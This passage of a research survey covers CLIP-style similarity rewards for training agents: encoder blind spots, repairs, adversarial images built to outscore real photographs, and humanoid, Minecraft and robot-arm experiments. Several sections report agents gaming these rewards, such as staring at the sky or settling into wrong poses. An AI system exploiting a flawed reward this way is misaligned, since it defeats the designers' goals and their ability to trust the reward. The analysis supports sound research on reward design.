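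Random guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right. An encoder that gives the two images nearly the same embedding does worse, because it tends to match both to the same description, which is wrong for one of them. OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14, 224-pixel images) got 19.3% of the pairs right.

Larger encoders did better, but not consistently. The best of the ten that Tong and colleagues tested scored 39.3%. A version of the same encoder that takes larger images classified ImageNet photographs more accurately but scored only 34.8%, and the largest encoder, with five billion parameters, scored 33.3%. More parameters and training data helped only with color and the state of an object. ImageNet accuracy, a common way to compare encoders, is thus a poor guide to whether an encoder's embeddings will distinguish an open drawer from a closed one.

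Later work has tried to repair existing encoders. *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from unCLIP, an image generator that turns a CLIP embedding back into a picture. If the new picture shows the object facing the wrong way, the embedding probably did not record the direction. Li and colleagues freeze the generator and train the encoder so that the generator reconstructs the original picture more accurately, which forces more detail into the embedding. Freezing the generator also keeps the embeddings close to their original form, so they still match those from CLIP's text encoder. The MMVP-VLM score rose from 19.3% to 32.6%. Training the generator as well improved the reconstructions slightly further but lowered the score to 27.4%.

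*Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines reconstruction with a contrast between images. Its method, DCR, trains the encoder so that a frozen generator responds similarly to a picture and an altered version of it, but differently to other pictures. DCR raised the same CLIP model's score to 33.3%. It reached 43.0%, the best score in the paper's comparison, with SigLIP, a later encoder that also learns from captioned images.

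The table shows how many of the 15 pairs in each pattern the encoders get right, calculated from the percentages Han and colleagues list. The benchmark contains no robots, so the tasks only illustrate what each blind spot could disrupt.

| Pattern | A task it could spoil | CLIP | un²CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP with DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Turning a mug's handle to the left | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
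| Presence of specific features | Putting the lid on a jar | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| State and condition | Opening a shut drawer | 3 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | Placing two blocks in a bowl instead of one | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Position and relation | Opening the left drawer instead of the right | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Color and appearance | Picking the red cup instead of the yellow one | 8 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
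| Structure and physical characteristics | Folding a towel | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Text | Pressing the button marked "stop" | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Photographing a parcel from above | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| All patterns (out of 135) | | 26 | 44 | 51 | 58 |

Newer encoders are better at telling open from shut and one object from two, but hardly better at telling left from right. None of the six encoders that Han and colleagues compare, with or without repair, gets more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs or 5 of the 15 position pairs right. An agent told to open the left drawer could therefore earn about as much reward for opening the right one. With only 15 pairs per pattern, though, a difference of one or two pairs may be due to chance.

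Some of the later encoders' lead may also come from how Tong and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for pictures that OpenAI's CLIP confuses, so an encoder that makes as many errors, but on different pictures, would still score higher. For the same reason, CLIP errs more often on these pairs than on ordinary ones.

Repairs can also make an encoder less accurate on other tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, point out that un²CLIP lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 62.4%. An agent that has to find a mug before turning it might lose more from this than it gains. But an earlier repair called DIVA raised the MMVP-VLM score to 25.9% without changing ImageNet accuracy. Wang and colleagues' own method, which uses no image generator, raised the score to 24.2% and slightly improved ImageNet accuracy.

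The orientation results for un²CLIP also show that an encoder can record a detail without being able to match it to words. In one example from Li and colleagues, the generator uses the repaired embedding to draw an object facing the correct way. Yet the same encoder matches none of the 15 orientation pairs to their descriptions. A goal picture might therefore work where a goal sentence fails, because comparing two images doesn't require the encoder to connect a direction with the word "left".

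An embedding can also depend on where an object appears in the image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) finds that even recent CLIP variants have a systematic bias toward the center of the image, and that better perception of detail does not necessarily remove it. With such an encoder, a robot's reward may depend on whether the camera is centered on the drawer.

### Word order and negation

The text encoder can also cause a blind spot. "Put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" contain the same words but describe different goals. Two such captions presumably rarely appear in the same training batch, so training does little to make CLIP separate them. If the two sentences get nearly the same embedding, every image gets nearly the same reward for both, however well the image encoder represents the scene. NegCLIP, a variant discussed in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, is meant to fix this by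 adding wrong captions to the training data that are deliberately hard to distinguish from the right ones.

Negation poses a similar problem. Captions usually describe what a picture shows and seldom what is missing from it, so CLIP has few chances during training to learn how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. The embedding of the goal "a door that is not open" could therefore be close to that of "an open door". MMVP-VLM tests neither word order nor negation, so the progress in the table does not show that newer encoders handle them better. Pairing a recorded robot trajectory with a reversed or negated instruction tests them more directly.

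### Do scores rise as a task progresses?

A similarity reward has to rank the states on the way to the goal as well as the goal itself. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) tested this with images from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They drew pairs of moments from random and mediocre attempts and checked whether the image with the higher true reward was also more similar to the instruction. Without further training, SigLIP2, a successor of SigLIP, ordered only 46.85% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

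They then fine-tuned copies of this encoder on the same 132 expert demonstrations, changing only the training objective. Earlier comparisons had often changed the encoder and the data as well, so nobody could tell which of them caused an improvement. An established objective called LIV reached 52.07%. The best result, 68.88%, came from a simple objective called the triplet loss, which compares an earlier and a later image from the same demonstration:

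loss = max(0, S(ℓ, earlier image) − S(ℓ, later image) + α)

Here S is the similarity to the instruction ℓ. The loss is zero once the later image scores higher than the earlier one by at least the margin α.

The test used three tasks that Roy and colleagues had left out of training. They also measured how consistently the score rises during expert demonstrations of these tasks, using a correlation that is 1 if the score rises at every step and negative if it tends to fall. The table shows the results for scores averaged over three camera views.

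| Task | Pairs ordered correctly, before tuning | After tuning with triplet loss | Correlation with progress, before tuning | After tuning with triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 40.5% | 76.4% | −0.56 | 0.95 |
| Opening a drawer | 42.1% | 67.0% | −0.29 | 0.90 |
| Opening a door | 57.3% | 65.0% | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Before tuning, the score tended to fall while an expert pressed the button. Tuning fixed this, but pressing a button depends mostly on bringing the arm close to it. Opening a door requires the arm to reach the handle and then move the door, and no objective produced a correlation above 0.15 on that task. An agent that followed such a score closely would get little guidance toward opening the door.

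The door results also show that an average over pairs can mislead. The tuned encoder orders 65% of the door pairs correctly, almost as many as for the drawer, yet its score barely tracks a successful opening. Many pairs from random attempts presumably differ in obvious ways, such as the arm's distance from the door, while an expert demonstration also includes states where the door itself moves.

### Rewarding closeness to a cow

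Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) directly measured what a similarity reward responds to in the video game Minecraft. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* starts from MineCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on narrated gameplay videos. MineCLIP compares the last 16 frames of the game with a written task, such as hunting a cow. Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the target animal is in view, whatever the agent is doing.

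They wanted the reward to grow as the agent approaches, so they used the animal's apparent size as a stand-in for progress. During training, their model CLIP4MC sometimes treats a correctly matched video as a mismatch. The probability of this is

P = 0.5 · max(0, 1 − (target's share of the image) / τ)

where τ is a size threshold. The smaller the animal appears, the more often the model learns to push the video away from its description, so distant animals end up with lower scores.

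To check the effect, Jiang and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of a cow hunt and estimated the cow's largest apparent size in each stretch of 16 frames. They took a logarithm to spread out the small sizes and correlated the result with the reward. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, 0.66 for a version of MineCLIP they had trained on cleaner data, and 0.62 for the official MineCLIP. Squaring these correlations shows that size accounts for 66%, 44% and 38% of the variation in the reward in a linear fit.

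The cow's size on screen is a useful signal for an agent that has to find and chase it. Agents trained with CLIP4MC killed the cow in 39.8% of attempts, compared with 11.6% for the official MineCLIP. But the cow also fills the screen when the agent just stands next to it, so the correlation with size cannot show whether the reward distinguishes hunting the cow from standing beside it. A model that tracked size perfectly would not distinguish the two.

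### Searching for the highest-scoring image

Existing pictures also cannot show how high the score of a wrong image could go. To find out, Freiberger and colleagues searched for single images that match many captions at once, which they call CLIPMasterPrints. For captions c₁ to cₙ, they looked for the image x that maximizes the lowest of its similarities:

score(x) = minₖ cos(E_text(cₖ), E_image(x))

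Using the lowest similarity prevents the search from perfecting the match with one caption while neglecting the others.

They ran this search in three ways. A free gradient search starts from random pixels and adjusts them in the direction that raises the score. A bounded gradient search starts from a real picture and can change each color value by at most 15 of 255 levels, so the result still resembles the original. The black-box search varies the input of an image decoder taken from the generator Stable Diffusion, and it uses only the resulting scores, without access to CLIP's internals.

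In one experiment, the captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The similarity between each real painting and its title was between 0.27 and 0.33. In another experiment, the captions named 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Freiberger and colleagues counted how many real photographs of those classes had a lower similarity to their label than the artificial image did.

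| Search | Similarity to the ten titles | Photographs outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Free gradient search | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% |
| Bounded gradient search | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% |
| Black-box search | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% |

ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so the image from the free search beat all but one of 1,250 photographs. It shows nothing a person would recognize. On classes that the search had not targeted, the images still outscored between 74% and 89% of the photographs. The bounded search also beat real photographs on two later models, SigLIP and BLIP, so the weakness is not specific to CLIP.

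The black-box result matters for planning because the search procedure resembles the cross-entropy method (CEM). The search found such images without gradients, but it had to score roughly 1.4 million candidate images, about 28 in each of 50,000 rounds. That is more than 150 times the 9,000 candidates per plan in the evaluation that Zhang and Li examined.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the high scores to a gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings, which occupy different regions of the shared space. Because of this gap, even a good match between an image and a text scores only about 0.3. Real photographs stay in the image region, but an artificial image can land closer to the text. When the goal is a sentence, an image of real success may therefore score 0.3 while an artificial image scores 0.54.

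Narrowing the gap between image and text embeddings helps only partly. Freiberger and colleagues shifted the two sets toward each other by a fixed amount, and the share of photographs that the free-search image outscored fell from 99.92% to 3.2%. But when they searched again on the shifted model, the new image outscored 63.2% of the photographs. A fix that works against known false positives may therefore fail once the search can adapt to it.

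### When the picture looks the same but the embedding moves

A pixel search can also move an embedding far away while barely changing the picture. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, found that CLIP places paintings by people and AI-generated paintings in different areas, although it was not trained to separate them. The two groups separate along the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. Asperti started from AI-generated paintings and followed the gradient to move their embeddings along the main direction, limiting the change to each color value and penalizing grainy patterns.

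For the four paintings that Asperti lists, no color value changed by more than 5% of the full range, and the results looked almost identical to the originals. But their embeddings moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of those two directions. The four originals lie 0.13 to 0.54 apart in that plane, so an almost invisible change moved a painting's embedding about as far as replacing the painting with a different one would.

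These distances allow a comparison with the CLIP-blind pairs. Asperti normalizes the embeddings to length 1, and projecting them onto a plane can only shorten distances. A move of 0.47 therefore means that the cosine between the original and the altered painting is at most

1 − 0.47² / 2 ≈ 0.89

These two nearly identical pictures have a lower CLIP similarity than the pictures in a CLIP-blind pair, which show visibly different things but have a cosine above 0.95. Asperti used a version of CLIP that takes larger images than the one Tong and colleagues used, but the two are closely related. Turning AI-generated paintings gray, an obvious change, leaves an average cosine of about 0.90 between the original and gray versions.

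The experiment covered only a few images, because each search takes a lot of computation. It also moved embeddings along a direction that separates kinds of paintings, not toward a goal sentence. For an agent, the effect matters mostly as a source of noise. A subtle change in texture or lighting that happened to align with such a direction could outweigh the difference between a shut door and an open one.

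### Which of these images an agent could reach

A robot cannot adjust thousands of color values independently, so it could not produce most of the images that these searches find. Freiberger and colleagues' results suggest that such limits lower the scores a search can reach. The free search scored highest, the one with bounded color changes scored lower, and the one restricted to a decoder's images scored lowest, although that last search also had to work without gradients. The bounded search gave poor results when it could change color values by at most 10 levels. A camera pointed at real objects restricts the possible images much further, but neither study measures how far the highest reachable score would then fall.

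The picture pairs have the opposite limitation. Their images are ordinary, and a robot could produce many of the same differences, such as an open or a shut drawer. But confusing two scenes harms an agent only if the agent can reach the wrong scene more easily or gets a slightly higher score there. If the goal is to open the left drawer and the robot starts in front of it, the robot may open the correct drawer even if the encoder cannot tell left from right.

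An agent can also find errors that nobody thought to test for. When Jiang and colleagues used the official MineCLIP reward to train agents to hunt a chicken, the agents tended to keep looking at the sky, which apparently earned a high reward. After a million steps of training, their success rate was zero. Jiang and colleagues blame training videos whose narration did not match what was on the screen. Any player can see the sky by looking up, but someone testing the encoder on pairs of animals would have had no reason to include that view.

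## Agents trained on CLIP similarity: the humanoid experiments and the effect of model size

Pairs of pictures show which scenes an encoder confuses, but testing whether an agent will end up in the wrong one requires training it on the similarity reward and checking what it does. In the most favorable results, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot on eight poses with CLIP similarity as the only reward, and it reliably held five of them.

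### Eight poses from one-sentence goals

The humanoid is a standard test body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its usual task is to stand up, with a reward based on the height of its center of mass. Rocamonde and colleagues replaced this reward with the cosine similarity between the camera image and a sentence describing the goal. Each run lasted 10 million steps, split into about 100,000 episodes of 100 steps. The robot received the reward at every step, so the best strategy was to reach a high-scoring pose quickly and hold it.

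The simulator does not track whether the robot is in the lotus position, so a person had to judge. The program saved a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps, or about 78 copies per run. For each pose, the team did four runs and picked the copy with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 episodes of that policy and estimated how long the robot held the pose, to the nearest quarter of the episode. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps.

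The table lists the results, with the prompts from the project's video page. Every goal sentence begins with "a humanoid robot".

| Pose | Rest of the goal sentence | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Seated, knees on the floor and facing out, feet facing in | 100% |
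| Standing up | "standing up" | Standing without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing with both arms up | 100% |
| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | Legs stretched out on the floor | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | Both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | Arms crossed, not just hands touching | 0% |
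| One leg | "standing up on one leg" | Only one foot on the floor, in balance | 0% |

These were the first sentences the team tried. For the three poses below 100%, they also tried other wordings and training settings, without much improvement.

Choosing the policy by its CLIP reward makes the five successes more convincing. If a saved policy had scored higher without kneeling, this choice would have favored it. But each figure describes only the best-scoring policy from four runs, so it does not show how often training succeeds. The rater also knew what the robot was supposed to do. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is basic and may be biased, and they published videos so others can judge.

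### Why three poses failed

Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from plain standing, which would fit its known weakness at judging positions. If they are right, these failures are false positives, because a robot that stands with its arms in the wrong place receives about as much reward as one that does the task. The researchers attribute the failures to the limited capability of current CLIP models and do not call them reward hacking, though the behavior is the same either way.

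The explanation fits crossed arms better than hands on hips. A robot that was only standing would be very unlikely to keep its hands on its hips for half the episode in 64 of 100 episodes, so the score must be at least slightly higher for that pose. The rater's criteria also exclude hands on the chest and hands that touch without crossing, possibly because the team saw such near misses.

Standing on one leg may have failed for a different reason. The humanoid's feet are round, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that balancing on one of them is very hard or even impossible in the simulator. However, *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the same project, reports that the robot can briefly stand on one leg and briefly cross its arms. The robot can therefore reach both poses, but it may not be able to hold either for 50 steps.

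The paper does not compare the CLIP scores of the correct pose and the pose the agent settled on, so the cause of both 0% results remains unclear.

### Changing how the scene looks

Before training, the experimenters gave the humanoid and its background more realistic colors and swapped a camera that followed the robot for a fixed one pointed slightly downward. The robot's body and the physics stayed the same. The agent had no control over the colors or the camera, so it was not tampering with its own reward.

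On the kneeling task, the success rate was 36% in the original scene, 91% with the new colors, and 100% with both the new colors and the new camera. The team did not test the new camera with the old colors. Since the robot could make the same movements in all three versions, the difference must come from the images that CLIP received. The five perfect scores therefore come from a scene that the team had changed to suit CLIP.

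Rocamonde and colleagues had already found that training in MountainCar succeeded only after they rendered the environment with realistic textures. They also tested CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. The CLIP reward was highest with the pole upright, and the trained agents always solved the task. The standard version ends an episode when the pole falls. The team removed this rule because, with it, an agent would learn to keep the pole up from any reward that is always positive, since longer episodes bring more reward.

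In these toy problems, one can plot the reward against a single number (the pole's angle or the car's position) and see whether it peaks in the right place. A humanoid's pose has too many dimensions for such a plot, so a wrong pose could score very high without anyone noticing unless an agent finds it.

### Larger encoders and the EPIC distance

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel with four CLIP models of different sizes. The success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller ones (RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14) and 100% with the largest, ViT-bigG-14.

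They also measured how well each model's reward matches human labels, using the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). This compares two reward functions without training an agent:

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards after removing differences that cannot affect which policy is best. D is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

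In this case, the true reward is 1 for images that a person labeled as kneeling and 0 for all others. Both rewards depend only on the state the robot reaches, so the correction merely subtracts a constant, and the correlation becomes

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀) / σ

where p is the share of kneeling images, m₁ and m₀ are the average CLIP rewards of kneeling and other images, and σ is the standard deviation of the CLIP reward over all images. Suppose half of the images show kneeling, the averages are 0.30 and 0.26, and σ is 0.04. Then ρ and D are both 0.5.

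The EPIC distance improved smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of model size, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. A small shift in scores can produce such a jump. As the encoder improves, the score for kneeling may gradually catch up with the score for the best wrong pose. The agent's behavior changes once kneeling scores higher, much as a reward difference of 0.05 decided the outcome in the earlier reweighting example. The smaller models may instead have scored kneeling highest but given the agent too little guidance to find it.

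Lindner and colleagues provide some evidence that similarity can be highest in the wrong states. In preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, they saw behavior that "looked like reward hacking", which they do not describe. It disappeared entirely with bigger models. They were somewhat surprised to find so little reward hacking overall, and they name robustness to optimization pressure as the first major open question.

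A low EPIC distance does not guarantee good behavior. Rocamonde and colleagues write that the quality of the best policy for the CLIP reward depends entirely on ρ, but this is too strong, because a correlation can be high even when one state is scored badly, just as an average prediction error can be low despite one large error. Suppose that 500 kneeling images score 0.30, 499 other images score 0.20, and one image of a crouching robot scores 0.35. D is then about 0.05, close to the ideal value of 0, yet an agent that maximized the score would crouch instead of kneeling.

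Such cases are even harder to detect because the labeled images all come from a training run with the largest model. A smaller model might give its highest score to some odd pose, but that pose appears in the data only if the robot happened to pass through it while learning from the largest model's reward.

The size comparison is also narrow, covering only one pose and two runs per model because human ratings are expensive. The smallest model is OpenAI's original CLIP model, while the other three were trained on a different and much larger set of images, so it differs from them in more than size.

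### Subtracting what the goal shares with any scene

An image of a kneeling robot matches "a humanoid robot kneeling" partly because it shows a robot at all. Rocamonde and colleagues propose goal-baseline regularization to reduce the influence of such shared content. It needs a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the camera image, all scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward is

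R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point on L closest to s, and α sets the strength of the regularization between 0 and 1.

The vector from proj(s) to s stands at a right angle to the line, and g lies on the line. By Pythagoras' theorem, the reward therefore splits into two penalties:

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖proj(s) − g‖² − ½ (1 − α)² ‖s − proj(s)‖²

One penalty measures the image's remaining distance to the goal along the line from the baseline to the goal, and the other measures the image's distance from that line. At α = 0, both have full weight and the formula reduces to cosine similarity. At α = 0.5, the distance from the line has a quarter of its full weight, and at α = 1 it has none.

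At α = 1, the reward depends on the image only through its similarity to the goal minus its similarity to the baseline. The example below uses invented similarities and assumes that the goal and baseline sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Rewards are comparable only within a column.

| Image | Similarity to goal | Similarity to baseline | R at α = 0 | R at α = 0.5 | R at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
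| Robot standing, clear view | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.300 | 0.802 | 0.970 |
| Robot kneeling, poor view | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.290 | 0.816 | 0.991 |
| Tangle of limbs, hardly a robot | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.150 | 0.781 | 0.991 |

Without regularization, the standing robot scores highest because it is easier to recognize as a robot. With moderate regularization, the kneeling robot scores highest. With full regularization, it still outscores the standing robot but ties with the tangle of limbs, because the reward no longer depends on whether the image looks like a robot. The method can thus remove an irrelevant advantage but also create new false positives. Rocamonde and colleagues note that the line may not capture everything relevant, so they treat α as a setting to tune.

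Most intermediate values of the regularization strength α gave a better reward than 0 or 1, and the smaller CLIP models benefited most. In MountainCar with realistic textures, stronger regularization made the reward curve resemble the slope of the hill. However, regularization did not improve the humanoid's behavior. All eight results in the table of poses come from runs without it. Adding it for the three poses that had failed made little difference at α = 0.2, and higher values made the results worse.

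*VLP* (2025) later tested the method on robot manipulation, but only at α = 0 and α = 1. Its own model, trained on preferences between videos, did better than the method at both settings. A related score in *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty for resembling the starting image. On frames from successful simulated attempts, this score moved in the right direction in 72% of transitions between task stages. The paper's training runs add the score to a hand-written reward, so they do not show what happens when an agent maximizes similarity alone.

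### Household tasks and phone apps

Baumli and colleagues tested CLIP rewards on tasks that involve objects. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen in first person, the agent has to find an object, lift it or place it near another one. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone, the agent has to open one of ten common apps or, in a harder version, one from a set with fifty more. The agents started from random behavior and learned only from the binary CLIP reward described earlier.

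The CLIP reward and the true reward rose together on these tasks, with a systematic gap between them. Baumli and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the CLIP reward. But they measured the CLIP reward on the goals used in training and the true reward on goals the agent had not trained on, so part of the gap may be due to new goals being harder.

The true reward never dropped within the training budget, but false positives can become more common without such a drop. In the earlier example where successes and false positives earn the same reward, both become more common, so the two plotted rewards would also both rise, with a gap between them.

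Baumli and colleagues compared encoders from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on recorded Playhouse attempts. They measured precision, the share of rewarded states that are true successes, and recall, the share of true successes that earn the reward. Low precision is worse for an agent than low recall, because it means many rewarded states are false positives. Larger encoders did better on this test, as in the kneeling experiment, but the improvement was more gradual. Agents trained on the larger encoders' rewards also completed more tasks.

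On the phone tasks, descriptive prompts of the form "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than commands such as "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because captions on the internet usually describe pictures and rarely give instructions. Zhang and colleagues also word their goals as descriptions of the finished state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

### Why these runs put limited pressure on the score

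The poses are an easy test in one respect, because the humanoid's body is both the most visible thing in the picture and the whole task. The agent has no door or other object to leave untouched. Finding an object or opening an app also changes most of what the camera or screen shows. Lifting and placing objects are harder tests, because success can depend on a small change in the picture.

Baumli and colleagues' reward also gives an agent nothing extra for finding strange views that score far above the threshold, because the episode ends once the goal's probability passes it. The agent can still be rewarded for a false positive just above the threshold.

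Neither group trained for much longer to see whether the result would hold. Rocamonde and colleagues rated only one policy per pose, so their results cannot show whether true success had already begun to fall or would have fallen later. In a run of 100,000 attempts that starts from random behavior, the robot also has to learn to control its body, which leaves less training for finding flaws in the score.

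### Later runs with the same reward

Luo, He and colleagues (2024) came closest to repeating the humanoid experiments in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, where they compared the CLIP reward with their own method. They kept the largest CLIP model but used a different simulated humanoid, a different learning algorithm and only 2 million steps. They took the last policy of each run rather than the best-scoring one, and showed a video of it to 25 paid participants from outside the project.

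Of these participants, 64% thought that the video matched "a person doing splits", 52% accepted the lotus position and 48% accepted kneeling. Only 16% accepted a simulated dog as standing. These figures are shares of viewers, while Rocamonde and colleagues' success rates are shares of episodes, so the two are not directly comparable. The shorter training or the different body may explain part of the disagreement, but the results are clearly less impressive when outsiders judge them. The simulator provides a true reward for plain standing, on which the CLIP agent scored 247 points, compared with 288 for an agent trained on that reward.

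The same CLIP reward did much worse on tasks where a robot arm handles objects. Luo, He and colleagues added it to a signal for true success on 12 such tasks from Meta-World. The average success rate was 20.8%, compared with 50.6% for the success signal alone. For opening a drawer, the rate fell from 74.7% to 10%.

Goals that involve movement are also a problem, because a reward computed from single images cannot distinguish running from holding a pose that looks like running. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added CLIP similarity to the true reward of several humanoid tasks and trained for 10 million steps. The table gives the average true reward out of 1,000.

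| Task | True reward only | With CLIP similarity added |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 648 | 15 |
| Walking on slopes | 515 | 163 |
| Walking | 511 | 535 |
| Standing | 577 | 729 |
| Balancing on a board | 257 | 654 |
| Sitting on a chair | 822 | 294 |

Luo, Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse in running to the agent's incentive to repeat the single pose that best matches "running". This cannot be the whole explanation, because performance on sitting, which is a still pose, also got much worse. Luo, Zhang and colleagues also used ViT-H-14, the model size at which Rocamonde and colleagues' robot failed to kneel, and they trained a second network to approximate its scores instead of computing them at every step. Each average covers only three runs, and the results vary widely for some tasks.

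Video encoders do not necessarily solve the problem. Luo, He and colleagues tried to train the dog to walk with ViCLIP, a relative of CLIP that takes several frames at once, but the dog struck a pose and held it. In *ViSTa Dataset* (2024), Lindner and co-authors tested CLIP, ViCLIP and the language model GPT-4o on more than 4,000 videos of tasks with one or more steps. All three recognized objects well, but only GPT-4o scored noticeably above a trivial level on tasks where the order of steps matters.

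None of these works trains a humanoid on the similarity reward of a newer encoder for longer than the original 10 million steps. *RLZero* (2024) comes closest in its choice of encoder, SigLIP. But its agents learn from recorded data, so they cannot search for new high-scoring states, and its evaluation uses GPT-4o only to compare which of two behaviors looks better, not to check whether either succeeds. In July 2026, *VLM-AR3L* still used OpenAI's original ViT-L/14 for its CLIP comparison. That model is smaller than the one Rocamonde and colleagues needed to train the humanoid to kneel.

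## Agents trained on similarity that stopped short of the task

Fu and colleagues traced the gripper's path in two failed tasks. In one, the arm moved to where its gripper would be after opening the door, but the door stayed shut. In the other, the arm had to close a window by pushing its handle to the left, but it moved up to the window and stopped without touching the handle.

The paper describes the training of these two agents inconsistently. According to the text, they learned from similarity alone, but the figure's caption adds a reward for completing the task. The two descriptions imply different causes of failure. An agent trained on similarity alone may have reached the state that its reward ranks highest. With a success reward added, opening the door would have earned a much higher reward than positioning the gripper well, so the agent's problem would be that it never opened the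 door and never received that reward.

### Adding similarity to a success reward

A larger comparison in the same paper helps distinguish between these explanations. Fu and colleagues trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks for a million steps each, with five runs per task. The success reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The similarity reward came from LIV, a vision-language model designed for robotics, and was weighted by 0.05.

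| Training | Average of ten tasks | Opening the door | Closing the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success reward only | 37% | 50% | 100% |
| Success reward plus similarity | 28% | 0% | 100% |
| The same, taking turns with a second agent | 54% | 80% | 100% |
| The same, with similarity retrained after the first success | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Full method, which also uses a goal image | 76% | 100% | 100% |

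The drawer task is the clearest case of a faulty similarity score. Every agent with a success reward learned to close the drawer, so the closed state is easy to reach. Agents trained on similarity alone never learned to close it, and poor exploration is unlikely to be why. Either the encoder's output barely changes with the drawer's position, or the simulated drawer looks too different from the encoder's training images. Goal-baseline regularization, which subtracts what the goal shares with any scene, did not help on any of the ten tasks.

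With the door, by contrast, wrong scoring seems to have caused poor exploration. Adding similarity to the success reward lowered the success rate from 50% to 0%, but having the agent take turns with a second agent raised it to 80% under the same reward. Similarity adds at most 0.05 per step, while a step at the goal adds 1, so an agent that has opened the door a few times has a strong incentive to open it again. The similarity reward had apparently drawn the first agents to a place from which they never discovered the larger reward.

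The harm also depends on the encoder. With CLIP instead of LIV, agents that received both rewards succeeded in 38% of cases, about as often as those with the success reward alone, and they opened the door in 60%. The average drop with LIV, from 37% to 28%, is only four or five runs out of 50. Adding the similarity reward did not improve the average with either encoder unless further changes were made.

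Every method had a 0% success rate on two further tasks, inserting a peg and moving an object to a target. Because agents trained without similarity also failed, these results are only weak evidence about the encoder.

### Second agents and retrained similarity

In the turn-taking method, called relay, two agents alternate control of the arm, switching after a number of steps drawn at the start of the episode. One agent is rewarded for success and similarity and the other for success alone, but both learn from everything the arm does. If the similarity reward leads the first agent to a dead end, the second can move the arm away. The agents stop alternating once the program has collected 2,500 samples from successful attempts.

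Fu and colleagues also corrected the similarity itself. They left the encoders unchanged, added a small two-layer network after each one, and trained only these networks. The ranking loss, like the triplet loss that Roy and colleagues tested, trains them to score the better of two images higher by a set margin. Images from successful attempts count as better than images from failed ones, and within a successful attempt, later images count as better than earlier ones. With CLIP, the full method raised the average success rate from 38% to 70%. The gain was smaller when the goal's position changed between episodes. In that setting, the full method with LIV reached 64.6%, compared with 57.4% for relay alone and 49.8% for the success reward alone.

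The two remedies depend on each other. Without relay, the full method failed completely at opening the door and pressing a button, because the most useful comparisons require at least one successful attempt. Both remedies can make similarity a better guide, but they still need a program that recognizes success, which a similarity reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Reversed, negated and reordered attempts

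Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied tasks that take longer than the few seconds needed to open a door. In these tasks, an agent follows a written walkthrough one instruction at a time. They used three games. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the player gathers materials and has to survive. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player climbs ladders, collects keys and can die from falling. In their Minigrid task, the agent has to touch objects in a given order.

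Because these games look nothing like photographs, Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of expert play. They then changed correct pairs of recordings and instructions so that the two no longer matched:

- They played the recording backward.
- They negated the instruction, for example with "do not".
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side only.
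- They joined two pairs in the same way, then cut one part from one side.

The changed pairs still received high similarity in all three games, even though the fine-tuning had included pairs like them as examples to score low. Most of these high scores are clear errors, except when a recording of two tasks is paired with only the first instruction, because the recording does show the agent carrying out that instruction.

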